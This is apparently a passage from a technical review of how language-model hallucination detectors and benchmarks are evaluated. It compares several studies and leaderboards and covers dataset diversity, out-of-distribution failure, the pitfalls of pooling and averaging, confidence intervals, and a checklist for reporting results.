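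Users who act only on confident answers need to know how often those answers are wrong, which neither AUROC nor the Brier score shows directly. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports this error rate for six models that return a probability for the option they select. Solar Decide had a better AUROC than Kev 4B (0.811 against 0.784) and a better Brier score (0.134 against 0.173). But 10.8% of the answers to which Solar Decide gave a probability of at least 0.90 were wrong, compared with 3.0% for Kev 4B. Kev 4B gave probabilities that high on only 199 of 1,273 questions, compared with 1,017 for Solar Decide, so using only its confident answers would leave far more questions for a doctor.

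An evaluator with graded answers can correct a model's stated confidence. If a model states 90% confidence on a type of task but has been right 60% of the time, 60% is the better estimate. Zhang and colleagues built a method on this idea. For each new answer, it finds 50 similar earlier tasks on which the model stated a similar confidence, and calculates the share the model got right. It then shows the model this record, asks for a revised confidence and averages the two numbers. In 23 of 24 comparisons, the method's AUROC matched or beat that of a score based on agreement among ten samples, although the method generates only one answer. The method needs a record of graded tasks, and a record borrowed from another model can fail if the two models make different errors.

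## Combining several benchmarks

Evaluators who use several question sets can cover different kinds of failure, check whether a detector works on questions unlike those its developers used, and notice results that hold on only one set. The additional sets help only if they differ in ways that matter, and combining the scores into one number can hide differences between the sets' results.

### Five question sets in one experiment

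Farquhar and colleagues wanted a detector that works on unfamiliar questions without first seeing examples of right and wrong answers. Testing on trivia alone could not have shown this, so they used five datasets: TriviaQA for trivia, SQuAD for general facts, BioASQ for biomedicine, NQ-Open for questions people type into a search engine, and SVAMP for primary-school arithmetic word problems. SVAMP differs most from the others because the model has to calculate the answer instead of recalling it.

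Each test used 400 questions drawn at random from its dataset, with another 400 for methods that need training. Six models answered all five tests, giving the 30 combinations behind the average AUROC of 0.790. Each dataset has the same weight in that average, although the original datasets differ greatly in size.

Farquhar and colleagues compared semantic entropy with a classifier trained on a model's activations. The classifier did worse when they trained it on one dataset and tested it on another than when the training and test data came from the same dataset. With a single dataset, they would have seen only the better result. Semantic entropy needs no training, so it avoids this problem.

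The five sets are less varied than they look. SQuAD, NQ-Open and TriviaQA all ask for short facts that Wikipedia mostly covers, so a method that suits one will probably suit the others. Suppose the gap between two methods varies from set to set, and the gaps on any two sets have a correlation of ρ. Then *k* sets reveal as much about the average gap as this number of independent sets:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

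Five sets with a correlation of 0.8 between them are equivalent to about 1.2 independent sets, compared with 2.8 if the correlation is 0.2. BioASQ and SVAMP therefore probably add more to this experiment than a fourth set of general-knowledge questions would have.

### Detectors that fail on new questions

In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) tested several detectors that read a model's activations. They trained or tuned the detectors on RAGTruth, in which people marked unsupported statements in summaries, answers to questions, and descriptions written from structured data. They then ran them on SQuAD. The table gives the detectors' AUROC with LLaMA-2 7B.

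| Detector | RAGTruth | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Random forest | 0.70 | 0.50 |

All four fell almost to chance. Even the RAGTruth scores were partly misleading. ReDeEP, one of the best published detectors at the time, scored 0.73 on the three tasks together, but only 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on descriptions.

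Different base rates can explain the higher combined score, as in Cherif's combined test. The published precision figures imply that 82% of the descriptions in the test contained hallucinations, compared with about 34% of the other texts. A rule that flags only the descriptions would therefore catch 54% of the texts with hallucinations and pass 88% of the texts without them. The AUROC of a yes-or-no rule like this is the average of those two shares, or 0.71. Dubanowska and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could recognise the description task perfectly from the activations, since the task's prompts contain JSON data. A detector trained on all three tasks may have learned to recognise JSON.

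Activations still contained some useful signal. Logistic regression scored between 0.64 and 0.69 on each task separately, where recognising the task gives no advantage. However, the signal was weak and did not carry over to SQuAD.

### One method, three scores

Gao and colleagues reported in 2025 that a tiny fraction of a model's neurons, the units that make up the network, can predict hallucination. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the work with some changes. They took 2,000 questions from each of three sets and had Gemma 3 4B answer each question ten times. A program labelled a question "right" if the reference answer appeared in all ten replies and "wrong" if it appeared in none, and they discarded the rest. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to rely on as few neurons as possible. It used between four and nine of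 the 348,160 available.

The probe's AUROC was 0.974 on BioASQ, 0.811 on TriviaQA and 0.628 on NQ-Open. The average, 0.804, does not show how much the results varied between benchmarks. The probe would have looked nearly perfect if it had been tested only on BioASQ, while a researcher who used only NQ-Open might have abandoned the method.

Cavus and colleagues also tested each probe on the other sets. The table's rows show the training set and its columns show the test set. The diagonal figures come from separate runs, so two of them differ from those above.

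| Trained on | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.811 | 0.868 | 0.721 |
| BioASQ | 0.626 | 0.969 | 0.646 |
| NQ-Open | 0.684 | 0.809 | 0.702 |

The probes trained on TriviaQA and NQ-Open each did better on BioASQ than on the dataset they were trained on, so right and wrong answers must be easier to tell apart on BioASQ, whichever probe is used. The order was the same for MedGemma, a related model with extra medical training, with scores of 0.955 on BioASQ, 0.735 on TriviaQA and 0.612 on NQ-Open. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one model.

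BioASQ's mixture of question types may be part of the reason. A reply is far more likely to contain the word "yes" than a long reference answer. If the sample included both yes/no questions and questions with long answers, the program would have marked many of the yes/no replies as correct and many of the others as incorrect. A probe could then score well by recognising the type of question, much as the RAGTruth detectors could recognise JSON. The BioASQ probe's poor results on the other two sets fit this explanation but do not prove it. Scoring each question type separately would test it.

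NQ-Open stores far fewer accepted answers per question than TriviaQA, so exact-word matching will label more correct replies wrong. Such errors pull AUROC towards 0.5. To lower AUROC from 0.811 to 0.628 on their own, these errors would have to make up about 59% of the answers labelled wrong, or 35% if the true NQ-Open figure is 0.702. Those shares seem high for a small model that lacks many of the answers, so incomplete references probably explain only part of the gap. Cavus and colleagues suggest that answers to open web questions vary more and give a probe less to learn from.

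Chance also affects the results. The two NQ-Open figures, 0.628 and 0.702, come from the same model and question set, so runs can differ by about 0.07. The gap between NQ-Open and BioASQ is much larger, at about 0.27.

All six transfers in the table beat chance, which seems to contradict Dubanowska and colleagues, but the tests were not equally hard. Cavus and colleagues tested transfer between sets of questions with mostly short answers and removed the uncertain cases, while Dubanowska and colleagues tested transfer from a mixture of document-based tasks to SQuAD. A probe can also rank answers well on a new dataset even when its original cut-off no longer works. The NQ-Open probe had an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ but a balanced accuracy of only 0.540, so without a new cut-off its yes-or-no verdicts would have been barely better than chance.

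### When scores are comparable

In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov express a detector's score as a formula with two inputs, the detector *d* and the benchmark *B*:

*S*(*d*; *B*) = average of μ(ℓ̂, ℓ) over the items in *B*

Here ℓ is the correct label for an item, ℓ̂ is the detector's output converted to the benchmark's format, and μ is the metric that compares them. Changing the benchmark can change every part of the right-hand side even if the detector stays the same.

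Belikova and Rykov conclude that scores from two benchmarks are directly comparable only if six things are similar enough: what counts as a hallucination, the unit of text being judged, the available labels, how the detector's output is converted, the metric, and the mix of items. The mix depends partly on where the errors came from. Some benchmarks collect errors that models made in normal use, some provoke errors by withholding information, and others, like MedHallu, have a model write false answers on purpose.

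The studies of semantic entropy and hallucination neurons are an example of why the conditions matter. Both used BioASQ and reported AUROC, but they had little else in common.

| | Farquhar and colleagues | Cavus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions scored | A random sample | Only those with ten right or ten wrong replies |
| Replies graded | One per question, at a low temperature | Ten per question, at a temperature of 1 |
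| Grader | GPT-4 compares meanings | A program searches for the reference answer |
| Labelled answers the detector learns from | None | Answers from the same question set |

The neurons' score of 0.974 on BioASQ therefore does not show that they detect errors better than semantic entropy does. A researcher would have to run both methods on the same replies with the same labels to find out.

The choice of metric alone can reverse a trend. Belikova and Rykov scored one person's markings of false words in a text against two references built from the other annotators' markings. The first reference contained the words that most of the others had marked, and the second contained the words that any of them had marked. When the same markings were scored against the second, broader reference instead of the first, the score fell from 0.574 to 0.239 on a metric that requires markings to cover most of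 each reference passage, but rose from 0.410 to 0.750 on one that only requires markings to lie inside a reference passage.

They recommend that researchers report where a detector's training labels came from, how they chose its cut-off and how they combined its verdicts, along with the final score.

### How HalluLens and FACTS divide the problem

Bang and colleagues divide hallucinations by what the text conflicts with. Intrinsic hallucinations conflict with the input, such as a document the model has to summarise. Extrinsic hallucinations conflict with the training data. For the intrinsic kind, HalluLens points evaluators to three existing benchmarks. For the extrinsic kind, it has three new tests:

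- PreciseWikiQA asks 5,000 short questions based on Wikipedia, with 500 pages from each of ten levels of difficulty. A language model writes new questions for each evaluation, so that developers cannot train on them.
- LongWiki asks 250 questions that need at least a paragraph, and checks each claim in the reply against Wikipedia.
- NonExistentRefusal asks about animals, medicines, businesses and other things that do not exist, and counts how often the model treats them as real.

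The table gives results for five of the 13 models. Lower is better in the first and third columns, and higher is better in the second.

| Model | Short questions: wrong, of attempted | Paragraphs: supported claims | Invented things: accepted as real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 26.8% | 56.9% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 45.2% | 71.0% | 42.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 51.3% | 65.2% | 39.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 78.1% | 52.8% | 29.6% |
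| Mistral-7B | 81.2% | 39.5% | 86.4% |

Llama-3.1-405B had the lowest error rate of all 13 models on short questions and on questions about invented things, partly because it declined to answer 57% of the short questions. GPT-4o's paragraphs had the largest share of supported claims. An evaluator who used only one of these tests would have missed a failure that another exposed.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* has four parts, one for each source of the model's information: its own memory, a document, an image or a web search. The score for each part is the percentage of acceptable replies, and the overall score is the plain average of the four. These are some of the results from December 2025.

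| Model | Overall | Document | Image | Memory | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 69.0 | 46.1 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 74.2 | 46.9 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| o3 | 52.0 | 36.2 | 39.9 | 57.1 | 74.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 51.3 | 62.1 | 39.2 | 30.6 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 45.9 | 58.3 | 41.5 | 16.0 | 67.9 |

The overall scores of o3 and Claude 4.5 Opus are less than a point apart, but Claude leads by 26 points when answering from a document, and o3 leads by almost 27 when answering from memory. The two models are therefore not equally suited to a company that wants a tool for reading contracts.

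### Do the rankings agree?

One way to compare two leaderboards is to count the pairs of models that both rank in the same order. Unrelated rankings would agree on about half of the pairs. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) provides a reference point because it generated the same kind of hallucination test from Wikipedia three times and compared the resulting rankings. The table converts its published correlation, and one from HalluLens, into percentages of pairs in agreement. The other figures are calculated from the models' published scores.

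| Source | Rankings compared | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Deniz and colleagues | Repeated versions of one test | 87% |
| Deniz and colleagues | An established test and a newly generated one | 88% |
| Bang and colleagues | Two ways of inventing names | 79% |
| Bang and colleagues | Short questions and paragraphs | 72% |
| Bang and colleagues | Short questions and invented things | 72% |
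| Bang and colleagues | Paragraphs and invented things | 67% |
| *The FACTS Leaderboard* | Document and memory | 59% |
| *The FACTS Leaderboard* | Memory and search | 57% |
| *The FACTS Leaderboard* | Document and search | 54% |

Even repeated versions of one test disagree on the order of about one pair of models in eight, often because the two models are nearly tied. In the comparison with the established test, 13 of the 14 models scored between 85.6% and 92.9% on the new questions. Agreement is lower between different tests and lowest between the parts of FACTS, where a model's rank on one part barely predicts its rank on another. However, each FACTS agreement figure is based on only 15 models, so it is uncertain by almost 20 points either way.

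Besides differences in skill, scoring rules and question selection may affect how models rank on each test. FACTS counts an abstention as a failure in the memory test, and GPT-5 mini declined 68% of those questions. Of the questions it attempted, it got 50% right, while Claude 4.5 Opus got 36% right. Question selection may also have lowered Gemini's search scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash came second of 15 on documents but last on search. The developers removed search questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, and for parts of the set they also removed questions that Gemini models could answer with a search.

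### What averages hide

Suppose an evaluator asks two models 2,000 general questions and 400 medical ones. The table shows the share of all questions in each set that each model answers wrongly.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| General, 2,000 questions | 10% | 20% |
| Medical, 400 questions | 40% | 25% |
| Plain average of the two rates | 25% | 22.5% |
| All 2,400 questions together | 15% | 20.8% |

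Model B scores higher on the plain average, but model A scores higher when the evaluator pools the questions, because five out of six are general. Neither number shows that A is better for general questions and B for medical ones. The FACTS search test is a real example of pooling groups of unequal size. Of its 1,884 questions, which are of four kinds, 932 were made by a program that added a step to simpler Wikipedia questions. People wrote another 328, which together count for about a third as much as the program's questions.

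Averaging the rates gives every set the same weight, but sets with a wider spread of scores have more influence on the ranking. In FACTS, memory scores range over 61 points and search scores over only 24, so memory separates the models much more. A test that has become too easy has almost no influence. Bang and colleagues report that by December 2024 many leading models had hallucination rates below 5% on one of the summarisation tests that HalluLens recommends. Adding such a test to an average makes every strong model look more reliable without helping readers choose between them.

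An average is also hard to interpret when its parts measure different things. *PRISM* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) averages the rates of four errors: false knowledge, missing knowledge, faulty reasoning and failure to follow instructions. The last includes using a comma when the prompt forbids commas, which is neither false nor unsupported. The rankings of the 24 models on the four rates were only partly similar, and those for false knowledge and instruction following were the least similar. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average, 13.9%, and Gemini 3 Pro the second lowest, 14.3%, but those averages don't show which model states more falsehoods.

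Deniz and colleagues found an extreme case in an established safety leaderboard, which averaged seven tests of whether models refuse harmful requests with two tests of whether their output contains harmful language. The average ranked about 49% of pairs of models in the same order as a new refusal test did, no better than chance. The seven refusal tests alone matched the new test's order on about 84% of pairs. Models that refuse a lot tended to do well on the refusal tests and badly on the harmful-language tests, so the two kinds of score cancelled out in the average.

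Pooling answers can falsely raise or lower a detector's AUROC. It raised ReDeEP's score on RAGTruth because the tasks had different base rates. It can lower a score when confidence is higher on one set than on another. Suppose a detector gives right answers a confidence of 0.9 and wrong answers 0.8 on arithmetic, but gives right answers 0.5 and wrong answers 0.4 on history. Its AUROC is 1 on each set. If the two sets have the same number of right answers and the same number of wrong answers, the pooled AUROC is 0.75, because every wrong arithmetic answer ranks above every right history answer.

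Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, tested a detector that measures how widely a model's activations spread out. Its AUROC was 0.92 on multiplication, 0.69 on historical dates and 0.53 on counting words, but 0.57 on all three together. They then compared each answer's score with the scores of the same answer after small changes to its number. On the pooled questions with the smallest errors, this raised AUROC from 0.56 to 0.96. The correction is easy when every answer is a number, but would be harder for names or explanations. The researchers also wrote the false answers, so the result may not hold for errors that models make.

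### How much of a difference is chance?

If a model gets 50% of 400 questions right, its accuracy has a 95% margin of error of about 5 points either way. Two models tested on separate samples of that size need to differ by about 7 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If both models answer the same questions, and exactly one of them is right on 20% of those questions, the margin on the difference shrinks to about 4.4 points. Averaging one model's accuracy over five sets of 400 questions reduces its margin to about 2.2 points.

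Those margins cover only the uncertainty from the choice of questions within each set. The choice of sets can matter much more, as it does for the hallucination neurons. If the three sets were a random sample of all possible question sets, the average AUROC of 0.804 would have a margin of about ±0.43, which is too wide to be useful.

Farquhar and colleagues gave their averages without standard errors, arguing that the spread of scores reflects the chosen models and datasets more than the method, and that consistent results across datasets are better evidence. This is reasonable for the average. If two methods were equally good and the five datasets were independent, a given method would lead on all five only one time in 32. But the datasets are not independent, and neither are the 30 combinations, which reuse the same questions and models. A margin of error for each dataset would have helped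 readers judge the smaller differences.

Evaluators can estimate such margins by bootstrapping: drawing many new samples from the test items, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the scores for each sample. The organisers of a competition in detecting hallucinations about images drew 25,000 such samples, and *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026) reports that the order of neighbouring systems on the leaderboard was often unreliable.

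### Choosing and reporting a set of benchmarks

1. List the failures that matter for the intended use, and pick at least one test for each. For a tool that answers from documents, another closed-book trivia set would add little.
2. Compare the candidates' sources, answer lengths, prompts and graders. If two sets match on all four, drop one or count them as a single test.
3. Keep one set out of development. Choose the detector's settings and cut-off on the others, then run it on the remaining set once.
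4. Decide how small a difference the test has to detect. For two models near 50% accuracy, a margin of 5 points on the difference takes about 770 questions per model with separate samples. If both answer the same questions and exactly one is right on 20% of them, about 310 are enough.
5. Use the same grader and the same rule for abstentions on every set where possible, and state any exceptions.
6. Report each set separately, with its number of questions, base rate and margin of error. For a detector, add the score of a simple rule that looks only at the type of question or the length of the answer.
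7. If readers need a single number, average similar sets first and then average the groups. Base the weights on expected use and publish them. A service that gets nine general questions for every medical one should weight them 9 to 1, however many of each the benchmarks contain.
8. Recalculate the result with each set left out in turn, and report any change in the order. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, o3 leads Claude 4.5 Opus by 0.7 points overall. Without the memory test, Claude leads by about 8 points, and without the document test, o3 leads by almost 10.
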